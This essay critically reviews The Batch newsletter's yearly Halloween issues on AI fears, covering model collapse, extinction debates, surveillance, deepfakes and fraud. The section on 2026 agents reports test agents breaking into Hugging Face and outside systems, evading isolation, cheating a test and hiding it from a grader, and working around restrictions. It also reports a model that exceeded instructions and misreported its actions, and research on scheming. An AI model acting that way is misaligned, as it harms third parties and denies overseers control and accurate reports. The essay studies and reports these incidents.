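# The Batch's Halloween Issues on AI Fears

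## What the Halloween issues are and how each article is built

The Batch is the weekly newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company that teaches people to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the last week of October every year since 2019, a Halloween issue about fears of AI has replaced most of the usual news. Each issue contains four to six short articles, each on one fear, with subjects ranging from killer robots to a chip shortage to the end of human art. The writers describe the fear, collect events that seem to support it, judge how worried a reader should be and suggest a response. The eight issues so far are a small but unusually regular record of what worried people about AI each year and how a newsletter with a stake in the field responded.

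Much of that stake belongs to Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught machine learning at Stanford University and co-founded Coursera, a platform for online courses. He also founded DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI, whose software extracts data from documents, and runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in young AI companies. The Batch (2025) lists job openings at all three under the heading "Work With Andrew Ng" and advertises a Landing AI hackathon. In the 2023 issue, The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, Ng's evidence that talk of extinction frightens students away from AI comes from Kira Learning, which he identifies as a company in AI Fund's portfolio. Ng's companies do better when more people want to learn and use AI, and worse when fear or regulation holds them back. This doesn't make the newsletter's verdicts wrong, but a reader should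 know it before accepting them.

In his 2024 letter for The Batch, Ng called himself "strongly pro the AI community, and strongly pro open source". In September 2026, he noted in The Batch's *Who’s Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* that he had often written that fears of AI are overhyped.

The fear articles carry no byline and use an editorial "we", while Ng writes as "I" in the signed letter that opens each issue. It would be a mistake to read the articles as Ng's own opinions. In 2022, The Batch's *Happy Halloween! Neural Nets Awaken, Foundation Models Go Rogue* concluded that the safest course was to test every new model for potential harm and restrict the dangerous ones. A year later, Ng used his letter to attack proposals for governments to license large models. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled, but the article is more favorable to restricting models than Ng's letter is.

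### The eight issues

Ng's letters changed more over the years than the articles did. In the first Halloween issue, The Batch's *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis*, he listed unlikely reasons for an AI project to fail, such as a poltergeist in the hardware. The 2020 issue, *Halloween Special! Skeletons in the AI Closet*, opens with a mock glossary that defines "random forest", a standard machine-learning method, as the place where random witches live. The 2021 letter, in *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI*, is a string of puns, and the 2022 letter compares writing prompts to casting spells. The later letters are mostly serious. In 2023 and 2024 Ng argued against claims that AI could wipe out humanity, and in 2025 he launched a paid membership. In *Halloween 2026*, he wrote a few lines granting that the field has real problems while warning of fear-mongering.

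| Issue | Date | Fears covered | Ng's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | October 2019 | Rogue superintelligence; deepfakes; surveillance; biased data; lost jobs; a collapse in AI funding | Joke reasons for failed projects |
| 63 | October 2020 | Disinformation; national rivalries; the cost of giant models; unfair outcomes; unexplainable decisions | Joke glossary |
| 115 | October 2021 | Irresponsible tech giants; autonomous weapons; flaws passed on by foundation models; surveillance in democracies; the end of human art | Puns |
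| 168 | October 2022 | Conscious machines; a chip shortage; unfair hiring software; AI-designed chemical weapons; bots as coworkers | Prompts as spells |
| 220 | October 2023 | Deadly chatbot advice; AI-assisted crime; vanishing training data; lost jobs; hype and a bubble | Against extinction claims |
| 273 | October 30, 2024 | Energy use; regulation that stifles innovation; lost programming jobs; meaningless benchmarks; synthetic data | Motives for fear-mongering |
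| 325 | October 29, 2025 | Chatbot-fed delusions; an investment bubble; shrinking web data; autonomous weapons | Launch of DeepLearning.AI Pro |
| Halloween 2026 | October 2026 | Agents out of control; AI tools that take users' ideas and secrets; "Witch Hunts"; "the Mummy's Curse" | Short note on fear-mongering |

The emailed and web versions of an issue can differ a little. The 2024 article on regulation was emailed to subscribers as "Innovation Dies", but The Batch's online archive lists that fear as "Innovation Can't Win". The emailed introduction in 2025 included a warning about digital tricksters pursuing their own aims, though none of the four articles covered that fear. The web version, The Batch's *Monsters of AI*, has a line about autonomous weapons instead.

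### The template

Every fear article has a sentence or two under its title, ending in a question, such as whether anyone will ever understand what goes on inside a neural network. The body follows the same steps each year, though the editors adjusted the headings until 2024.

| Year | The fear itself | The cases | The verdict | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The fear | What could go wrong; Behind the worries | How scared should you be | What to do |
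| 2020 | The fear | Behind the worries | How scared should you be | What to do |
| 2021 and 2022 | The fear | Horror stories | A different, usually joking title each time | Facing the fear |
| 2023 | The fear | Horror stories | "How scared should you be" in two articles of five | Facing the fear |
| 2024 onward | The fear | Horror stories | How scared should you be | Facing the fear |

Each article opens with the fear in its strongest form, stated as a flat prediction. The 2020 article on unexplainable decisions says, "People will suffer harm without explanation or recourse," with no "might" and no mention of who believes it. This makes the fear quick to grasp and gives the rest of the article a definite claim to assess. But readers seldom learn who holds the fear in that form, or whether its more careful proponents would recognize it. Sometimes nobody could hold it quite as written. For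 example, the 2022 article about bots as coworkers imagines an office full of cheerful colleagues who never make a mistake and won't come to happy hour.

The cases come next, usually three to five in a bulleted list. The better ones are specific enough to check. The 2022 article on hiring software cited an investigation by *MIT Technology Review* in which two interview systems gave high marks for English to mock candidates who had spoken German. It also cited one by Bavarian Public Broadcasting in which a video system scored applicants differently if they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. In 2019 a separate part, "What could go wrong", came before the evidence and sketched a scenario, such as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human mental work, crashing markets and launching missiles. The editors dropped that part in 2020. The label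 "Horror stories", used since 2021, suggests events that have already happened, but some had not. In 2021 the "horror stories" about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs, were three things that *could* go wrong, taken from a paper by Stanford researchers.

The verdict is supposed to answer the question in its heading. In 2021 and 2022, when a joke replaced that heading, the verdict often didn't answer the question. In the hiring article, the verdict is headed "Bad performance review" and lists laws and industry initiatives. The judgement that most companies still keep people involved in hiring appears only in the remedy. Verdicts under the plain heading can also fail to answer it. The 2020 article on unexplainable decisions begins with people harmed by them, including thousands of residents of Arkansas and Idaho whose health benefits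 a model had cut. Its verdict then turns to a survey of technology workers in British finance, 89 percent of whom named lack of transparency as the main obstacle to using AI. The survey is evidence of a problem for people selling AI, but the writers didn't return to how many people such decisions harm, or how badly.

The remedies vary more than any other part of the articles. Some are meant for governments, and others for developers or the reader. The 2020 article on national rivalries calls on governments to ease visa rules for researchers, and suggests that conferences move to countries with more open borders. For fears about jobs, the 2019 issue of The Batch recommends lifelong learning, including online courses. This is reasonable advice, and DeepLearning.AI sells such courses. A few articles offer no real remedy. The one on human art ends by saying that the models will only get better,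 and the one on robot coworkers recommends programming the robots to be late for a meeting occasionally.

### One article in full: "Synthetic Data Distorts Models"

The template works about as well in the 2024 article on synthetic data as in any other. Synthetic data is text, images or other material that one AI model produces and developers use to train another. The Batch describes the fear that the web will fill up with such material, new models will learn from the output of old ones, and each generation will drift further from the real world until the models "eventually collapse". Researchers call this model collapse.

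A toy calculation shows why anyone would expect it. A bell curve is a simple model with a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Suppose you draw 100 numbers from the true curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. With *n* numbers per round, each fit multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/*n* on average, because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes. After *k* rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* times the original. For *n* = 100, that is about 37 percent after 100 rounds and under 1 percent after 500. The unusual cases disappear first, and the curve eventually narrows to almost a single value.

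If 10 of the 100 numbers in every round come from the true curve, the expected variance levels off at about 95 percent of the original instead of falling toward zero. A little fresh real data each round is enough to stabilize the curve. Language models are vastly more complicated than bell curves, so this proves nothing about them directly, but it does show that the dispute depends on whether real data stays in the mix.

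Under "Horror stories" the writers cited two studies. *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and elsewhere, warned of collapse, and the second study found sharp losses of quality and diversity. The remaining items explain why the practice will spread by listing reasons developers like synthetic data. It costs less than paying people to collect or label examples, arguably avoids copyright claims, and is less likely to expose personal information.

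*The Batch* argued against the fear of model collapse on two grounds. Some of the best models of the day, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 families, had trained partly on synthetic data without collapsing. And *The Curse of Recursion* found rapid decline when each model learned only from the previous model's output, but mixing in 10 percent real data curbed the decline significantly. The article concluded that collapse was "not a near-term risk" and "perhaps not any risk at all". As remedies, it suggested tracking generated data, filtering it out where necessary, watermarking it, and falling back on older snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive.

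That is a fair account of the paper, though the experiment was narrower than a reader might guess. Ilia Shumailov and his co-authors fine-tuned a small, 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training set for the next model, and repeated the process. The 10 percent was a fresh random sample of the original text at each step. The result shows that a known stock of human writing protects a small model in a laboratory, but a developer scraping the web in 2030 may not know which text people wrote.

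Later work has mostly supported the newsletter's view. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) had already found that if synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it, the error stays within a fixed bound however many generations pass. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counted eight different definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on conditions no sensible developer would create. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) is the exception. It proved that, for a simplified kind of model, even 1 percent synthetic data can stop further improvement as the training set grows. That result is more about a limit on improvement than about output getting worse, and it assumes that nobody selects or checks the synthetic examples, although developers do select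 them. The 2024 article's own example was Meta, which got more useful training data from its earlier Llama model by having it work in several steps than by simply asking for the data. The newsletter's claim that collapse was "not a near-term risk" looks right two years on, but its suggestion that it was "perhaps not any risk at all" went further than the evidence.

### How the verdicts fall

The seven issues from 2019 to 2025 contain 35 articles about fears. The Batch doesn't label its own verdicts, so the count below is an interpretation, and another reader would classify a few articles differently. It is based on both the verdict and the remedy in each article, because the writers' judgement can appear in either. A fear is *dismissed* if the writers call it unfounded or remote, *qualified* if they accept it but describe it as smaller, rarer or more mixed than the article's opening suggested,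 and *upheld* if they leave it at full strength. Proposing a fix doesn't count as softening a fear.

By that rule the writers dismissed 4 fears, qualified 22 and upheld 9.

The Batch dismisses four fears: rogue superintelligence and a funding collapse (both 2019), conscious machines (2022) and synthetic data (2024). It is clearest about conscious machines, where it saw no evidence that models have understanding or consciousness and promised to take further claims "with a shaker full of salt".

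The nine upheld fears are biased data (2019), unfair outcomes and unexplainable decisions (2020), irresponsible tech giants and autonomous weapons (2021), chemical weapons (2022), AI-assisted crime (2023), and stifling regulation and meaningless benchmarks (2024). The article on benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models, contrasts well with the one on synthetic data, which appeared in the same issue and also concerns contaminated training sets. For benchmarks, the writers of The Batch had measurements of models in actual use. Several models scored as much as 10 percent higher on a well-known set of school mathematics problems than on a fresh set of similar ones, and GPT-4 easily solved programming-contest problems from before September 2021 but did poorly on newer ones. The most likely explanation is that the models' training data included the answers. The writers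 called this "a serious problem with far-reaching implications" and did not retract any of the warning.

The other articles fall in between. In 2025, for example, The Batch treated delusions fed by chatbots as real and sometimes tragic, but added that they had affected very few people as far as anyone knew. All four articles that year belong to the qualified group.

Three of the fears classed as qualified are close calls. The 2019 article on jobs and the 2024 article on programmers nearly dismiss the fears they discuss. The 2025 article on autonomous weapons would count as upholding its fear if it didn't end with remarks on deterrence and fewer civilian deaths. Reclassifying all three would still leave 19 of the 35 fears as qualified.

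## Rogue AI and human extinction

The Batch has dedicated only one of its Halloween fear articles to human extinction, in 2019. Since then, Ng has argued about extinction in his letters, while the articles have covered the related fears of conscious machines in 2022 and agents in 2026. Agents are AI models that take actions by themselves, such as browsing or running code, to finish a task.

### Superintelligence and sentience

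"AI Goes Rogue", the 2019 article, imagines a program that becomes sentient, improves its own software and hardware, and then enslaves or exterminates us. To support this, the article compares computers with brains for speed and memory. It gives 60 miles per hour for signals in the brain and says light travels 1.5 million times faster, but the correct figure is about 11 million. Even with the right number, the comparison wouldn't show much, because a cheap phone also beats a brain by that measure and isn't a threat to anyone.

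The article called it "pure speculation" to expect general intelligence from machines taught to play games, monitor security cameras or solve linguistic puzzles. For a timetable, it cited "The Truth About AI", which it described as a 2016 book by the technology writer Martin Ford. The book is actually *Architects of Intelligence*, published in 2018, and the title given in the article comes from its subtitle. Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Ng, and asked for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 percent likely. Eighteen answered. The earliest guess was 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The average was 2099. These answers match the article's range of 10 to nearly 200 years.

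The conclusion that readers had "plenty of time to work on safeguards" is harder to defend because it fits only the far end of the range. In July 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works mainly on AI safety, addressed this kind of thinking in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He pointed out that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws and treaties can take decades to put in place.

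Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, which is sooner than anyone in Ford's book guessed. Other forecasters are more sceptical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it comes this century. That is still about half a century earlier than the average in Ford's book, though the definitions differ. "Linguistic puzzles" also turned out to be a poor example of a dead end, because today's most general systems grew out of models trained to predict text.

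Three years later, "The Black Box Awakens" returned to one part of the 2019 fear, that AI might become sentient. It reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Google had fired an engineer who became convinced that its LaMDA chatbots were sentient. Researchers thought an image generator had invented its own language, and an artist kept generating pictures of the same gruesome woman. The Batch attributed the LaMDA claim to human bias and the invented language to chance.

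That was sensible, because a model trained on human writing will produce fluent sentences about fearing being turned off whether or not it feels anything, so the engineer's transcripts couldn't settle the matter. But the writers also noted that science has no falsifiable test for self-awareness in a computer. Without one, their finding of "no evidence" is a reason to doubt claims of sentience but only a weak reason to deny sentience.

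Whether AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Both articles conflated the two, since in the 2019 article a machine has to become conscious before it can rebel. Bengio argued that consciousness may not matter to the risk at all. The risk depends on what a system can do and what goals it pursues, and a program could be capable and pursue harmful goals without being conscious.

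### Ng's 2023 letter

Ng's first serious Halloween letter is about extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, through misuse or by acting against human interests. In The Batch he argued as follows:

- He had asked worried people how it might happen. They suggested a bioweapon made with AI's help, or an AI that wipes us out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. He found this vague, amounting to "it could happen".
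- He can't prove that it won't happen, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us.
- The fear is already doing harm, because some high school students now want no part in AI.
- Many who warn of extinction are sincere, but others gain from it. Individuals get attention and speaking fees, nonprofits raise money, and legislators attract campaign contributions.
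- Lobbyists for some large companies are using the fear to argue for government licenses for large models, which would hurt open source and slow innovation.

Only the points about vagueness and proof are relevant to whether AI could kill everyone. The rest are about the fear's effects and who benefits from it, and they could all be true even if the fear were correct.

Ng was partly right about vagueness, but philosophers have written down a fairly definite argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it in five steps. First, people can't specify exactly what they want from an AI. Second, almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Third, AI that improves AI could quickly far surpass human ability. Fourth, a system with the wrong goal would then resist correction. Fifth, people would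 be unable to regain control. A critic can dispute a specific step, often the rapid self-improvement, which isn't possible with a bare claim that "it could happen". But the steps have no measured probabilities, and the argument includes little detail about how everyone would die.

The bioweapon worry was not especially vague either. A year earlier, the newsletter's own writers had endorsed the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons. Ng could have asked how a weapon that kills many people would kill everyone, which is a real gap in the scenario. In a September 2026 letter, he was more specific, citing an argument that the bottleneck in making a bioweapon is lab work and manufacturing, not intelligence. That claim can be checked, and it is a better answer than complaining that the scenario is vague.

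The comparison with aliens fails for a different reason. Making a decision under uncertainty requires a rough idea of the odds, not proof of a negative, and the analogy works only if the odds are about as small in both cases. Companies are spending billions of dollars to build AI, but none is making a similar effort to bring aliens here. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 percent. He was right to grant that such numbers can't drive policy alone, since being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting. But 5 percent is far from the tiny probability that would let us treat the danger like an alien invasion.

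Bengio went further and asked for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, whereas Ng put it on the pessimists. Bengio's standard is more reasonable if the risk is anywhere near 5 percent, because the loss would be total and permanent. If the risk is closer to one in a billion, his standard would stop almost any new technology. The disagreement therefore depends on how large the risk is, which Ng doesn't estimate in his letter.

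The students' worry is a harm if the fear is false, but some reluctance to join the field seems reasonable if it is true. Their feelings are not evidence either way.

The best-known reply to Ng came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. VentureBeat reported that Hinton was responding to an interview in the *Australian Financial Review* in which Ng had accused big technology companies of "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition, although people sometimes describe his comment as a reply to the letter. On October 31, 2023, Hinton wrote that one fact didn't fit Ng's "conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

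This is a good answer to the interview but a weaker one to the letter. Hinton gave up a job at a big technology company to give his warning, so it is hard to see him as a mouthpiece for one. But the letter had already allowed that many worriers are sincere. Even LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and on Ng's side of the argument, thought some of the company leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong. Business Insider quoted his complaint that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. An honest warning can still be useful to someone with a commercial motive. This objection is stronger than Ng's because it doesn't depend on judging whether anyone is sincere.

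The objection that licenses would suit the biggest companies is about policy, and licenses could be a bad idea even if the risk is real. Bengio thought that publishing models probably did more good than harm in 2024. He worried about later models because developers can't recall a model or fix its flaws once its parameters are public. He wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide which models are too risky to publish.

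### Who gains from fear, and who from calm

Ng returned to motives in 2024, devoting nearly all of his letter in The Batch to five incentives for AI scientists and developers to spread fear. Companies training large models can push governments to burden their competitors, including those who publish open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear also brings cheap publicity and lets a company or legislator pose as a savior. Finally, new rules create customers for businesses that help with compliance.

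He also offered a psychological explanation for how people become more extreme. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets praise or attention for it, and says something stronger next time. Commitment and consistency bias, the tendency to stay consistent with what one has already said, then leads that person to continue.

Consistency bias probably does affect some people, but it doesn't fit the most prominent ones very well. Bengio wrote that before ChatGPT he, like most AI researchers, had expected abilities like its own to be decades away. He changed his mind late in a long career, which is roughly the opposite of consistency bias. Ng was already comparing fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, so if a long record of public statements makes a view suspect, his is suspect too.

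Incentives affect how strongly a warning about AI counts as evidence. They can make the warning worthless, but they can't turn it into evidence of safety. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that you start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the risk is serious. If an executive warns of disaster but would have been just as likely to do so if the risk weren't serious, your estimate should stay at 5 percent. If a scientist then gives a warning, and the probability of that warning was 60 percent if the risk is serious and 20 percent if it isn't, your estimate should rise to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14 percent.

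The same reasoning applies to people who sell AI or courses in it. If they would call the fear overblown whether or not it was, their reassurance is not evidence either. Bengio pointed out that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding up AI. Ng was open about which side he was on, but his letter is one-sided because it lists motives for spreading fear and none for playing it down.

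Evidence that fear of extinction actually pays is thin. Swoboda and colleagues found none showing that talk of extinction had caused hype or investment. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that faster development then caused more worry. They also noted that academics, politicians and others without an executive's interests had signed a well-known public statement on the risk. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, so a suspicious reader can apply Ng's test here as well.)

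Ng seems to have recognized the problem near the end of the 2024 letter, where he conceded that anyone's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance matter most. This is correct, and it undercuts most of what comes before it. By his own standard, the letter adds little to the case against extinction risk, since it contains no new argument that the risk is small.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs see the public agreement as an unlawful deal among rivals that makes their subscriptions less valuable.

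That sounds much like Ng's earlier warning about large companies using fear to escape competition. But it is an allegation, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether companies had agreed to slow down out of greed or fear. The plaintiffs themselves don't treat the danger as invented. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control safety.

Ten days after the lawsuit, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns during testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After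 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Holding back a new product costs money, which is weak evidence against the idea that safety talk is only marketing. A company that wants to look like a savior might do the same, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November. Ng's list can explain both releasing a model and withholding one, so neither decision can show that the list is wrong.

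### The agents of 2026

The Batch barely mentions the subject in 2025. The only references are the line about digital tricksters and a mention of scheming models in the web address of that year's Halloween email. The email has no article about scheming models, and The Batch's website lists none.

There was research to write about. Six weeks earlier, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen et al., 2025) had described scheming as models covertly pursuing long-term goals that their developers didn't intend. The researchers studied milder, related behaviors, such as lying, sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. In their experiments, anti-scheming training cut the rate of such covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, though part of the drop may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

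In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Writing about the incident in The Batch on September 18, Ng saw no increase in the risk of human extinction and still considered such scenarios science fiction. He took AI's increased ability to attack computer systems seriously but didn't expect it to end the world. He blamed OpenAI's faulty containment and monitoring, and objected to treating agents as if they were people, comparing them to a hammer that isn't at fault when he misses the nail and dents the wall.

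Ng is right that a company shouldn't be able to excuse itself by blaming its own product, but who is responsible for an accident is a separate question from how bad accidents could get. He said that an unsafe hammer would be one whose head flies off at random, and that today's agents are not predictable, so by his own analogy companies are selling unsafe hammers. He thinks sound engineering can fix that, but he gave no reason to expect the fix to arrive before the agents become much more capable.

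He also made light of the number of agents. He thought press reports of a swarm of 1,200 were accurate but misleading, since his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. Six weeks later, "Dawn of the Agents", the lead article of the newsletter's own 2026 Halloween issue, disagreed. It said the break-in worked because of the number of attempts. It also reported that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorized messaging and about 700 of those broke in.

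Besides Hugging Face, the article reports that agents under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all acted beyond what their developers intended since the spring. In the July test, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. Others left around 18,000 posts on an old German wiki, and one got non-public access to an Australian government health statistics service, though not to patient records. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations' systems during security tests. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems, and Google says they stopped each time before finishing. A Meta model changed a real website's database.

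The figures for OpenAI come from the newsletter. The article's account of Anthropic's decision to cut internal tests off from the live internet matches the company's own October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic described the impact of the actions in that report as minimal, but found that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

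The writers concluded that the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing one narrow goal, passing a test, and weren't conspiring against humanity. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and they kept going to hide the cheating from a check that OpenAI's grader didn't perform. OpenAI attributed this to impossible tasks, training that had reinforced cheating, and agents picking up goals from one another.

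This is a useful correction to talk of a robot uprising, but it is less comforting than the writers made it sound. The usual argument for extinction risk requires only that access, persistence and concealment help a machine reach some ordinary goal, not that the machine hates us. These agents sought all three for a test score. But the incident doesn't support the more extreme steps in the argument. The agents exploited flaws that a skilled human could have found, and nothing in the episode suggests that people couldn't regain control.

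The 2019 issue described "rogue humans" as the danger for the time being and disobedient machines as a matter for the distant future. The 2026 issue reported disobedient machines at four companies, behavior that had not required AGI or sentience. It said the agents at Hugging Face had recognized the intrusion as unethical and gone ahead anyway.

Oddly, the proposed remedy became milder as the evidence became more worrying. The 2019 article called for international protocols like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2026 article recommends isolated test environments, tighter access, better monitoring, and training agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules, "rather than a pause in AI development". These are good ideas, but The Batch also reported that OpenAI already had monitors that would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance, and hadn't used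 them on those tests. If a leading company doesn't use the defenses it has, someone has to make it do so, and the article doesn't say who.

In his September letter opposing a pause, Ng argued that rivals abroad wouldn't stop. He also argued that engineers find problems by running into them, so a ten-year pause would delay safety fixes by about ten years. The second argument has some merit, since OpenAI did learn about faults in its training from the July incident. But it depends on safety research stopping along with everything else. Bengio proposed slowing the growth of capabilities and spending more on learning to control the systems, and researchers could do much of that work on existing models. A pause can also be short. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

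## Surveillance, deepfakes, weapons, harmful chatbots and lost jobs

Most fears in the Halloween issues are about police, criminals, armies and employers using AI, or people relying on it too much, rather than machines escaping human control. The editors returned to several of these fears a few years later, so we can see whether their judgement changed and how it compares with later events.

### Surveillance and bias

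In 2019 The Batch took up the fear that AI would make privacy obsolete. It cited a Carnegie Endowment finding that governments in over 40 percent of the world's countries used AI surveillance, and a Gartner report that more than half of US companies monitored their employees. It concluded that readers were probably being watched, and that it was an open question whether this was a sign of "pernicious things to come or an increasingly efficient society", though both could easily be true. The Batch called for AI experts to help lawmakers draft rules on collecting and analyzing data.

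Two years later, *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI Including Tech Giants, Explosive Drones, Surveillance Democracies* returned to the fear of surveillance, this time in democracies. Thousands of American police officers had used Clearview AI, a face recognition service, without asking their superiors. Over 400 police agencies had joined a network of license plate cameras run by Flock Safety. The Batch called face recognition "notoriously prone to misuse, inaccuracy, and bias" but opposed a ban because it might cede AI development to repressive regimes. It preferred rules requiring the systems to be transparent, auditable, explainable and secure.

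This argument rests on a confusion between developing a technology and using it. The American cities that had passed bans stopped their own police from using face recognition, and it's hard to see how that would help an authoritarian government. The proposed rules also wouldn't do much about one of the article's cases, in which Indian police allegedly used face recognition to target protesters, because police can do the same with an accurate, secure and fully audited system.

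Flock's network has since grown to about 5,000 police agencies, and in May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched it for federal immigration authorities. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the web, which is how Clearview built its own. It also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. In 2024 The Batch listed the act's restrictions on face recognition among its "horror stories" about regulation, although police face recognition is an application, and the same article recommended regulating applications instead of the underlying technology.

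The verdicts on bias are among the least reassuring in the series. In 2019 The Batch thought it "a good bet" that any system without an independent audit or certified bias-free data gave some people an unfair advantage. A year later it endorsed the author Cathy O'Neil's view that there were many more cases than the publicized ones. One of the publicized cases was weak. The article said that Apple's credit card had given women lower interest rates than comparable men, which would have benefited women. The best-known complaint was about lower credit limits, and in March 2021 New York's financial regulator reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The 2022 article on hiring software was milder and pointed to a New York City law requiring yearly bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 that had posted an audit.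 Nobody knows how many were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

### Deepfakes, disinformation and fraud

The 2019 article on deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI, predicted a flood of fakes that would destroy trust in everything from banks to democracy. Its best-known example was a video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words. The Batch acknowledged that someone had slowed the video down without using AI. The article said the danger was hard to gauge because there was little research on how fakery affects public trust. It expected an arms race in which fakers would probably keep an edge over detectors, and it suggested watermarks and blockchain records to show where an item came from.

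In 2020 the concern moved from making lies to spreading them. The Batch blamed recommendation algorithms that reward sensational falsehoods, and said a study had found YouTube's algorithm primarily responsible for the growing number of people who think the Earth is flat. That claim is too strong, because the study was based on interviews with 30 people at flat-Earth conferences. Nearly all of them said YouTube videos had changed their minds, which is good evidence of how they explain their beliefs but doesn't show how many viewers the algorithm converted. The Batch concluded that social networks were improving, but that propagandists were still finding ways around their defenses. For example, they could get a flagged post past Facebook's filter by changing its background color.

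The political part of the fear has not come true in the form the newsletter described. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known cases of AI use in the 2024 elections. Half involved no intent to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, as the Pelosi video was. The study isn't conclusive, because it leaves out any fakes good enough to escape notice, but it provides more evidence than the newsletter's writers had in 2019.

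The Batch came closer to the actual harm in a single sentence noting that people had used deepfakes mostly to harass individual women. Neither remedy addresses this. A watermark can prove that a sexual image is fake, but that does little for the woman in it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is more useful because it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, make sexualized pictures of real women on a large scale, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

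Fraud appeared in three issues. The 2019 article mentioned criminals who stole hundreds of thousands of dollars by imitating executives' voices. In 2022 The Batch reported that thieves had used a company director's cloned voice to steal about $35 million, and that over 1,000 LinkedIn profiles had computer-generated faces. Both reports were in the humorous article about robot coworkers, which had no advice about fraud. The Batch gave fraud its own article in 2023, describing a *Vice* reporter who got into his own bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. That article concluded that "AI security is a real problem", based mostly on flaws in chatbots and warnings from government agencies. It did not estimate how much money criminals were stealing with AI.

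Its advice to users included double-checking identities. A few months later, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call where everyone else was a fake that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer or another colleague, and he transferred about $25 million. The call was a sort of double check, but the criminals controlled it, so it's safer to hang up and call a number you already have. The case also supports the 2019 prediction that fakers would have an edge, at least over people relying on their eyes and ears.

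### Autonomous weapons

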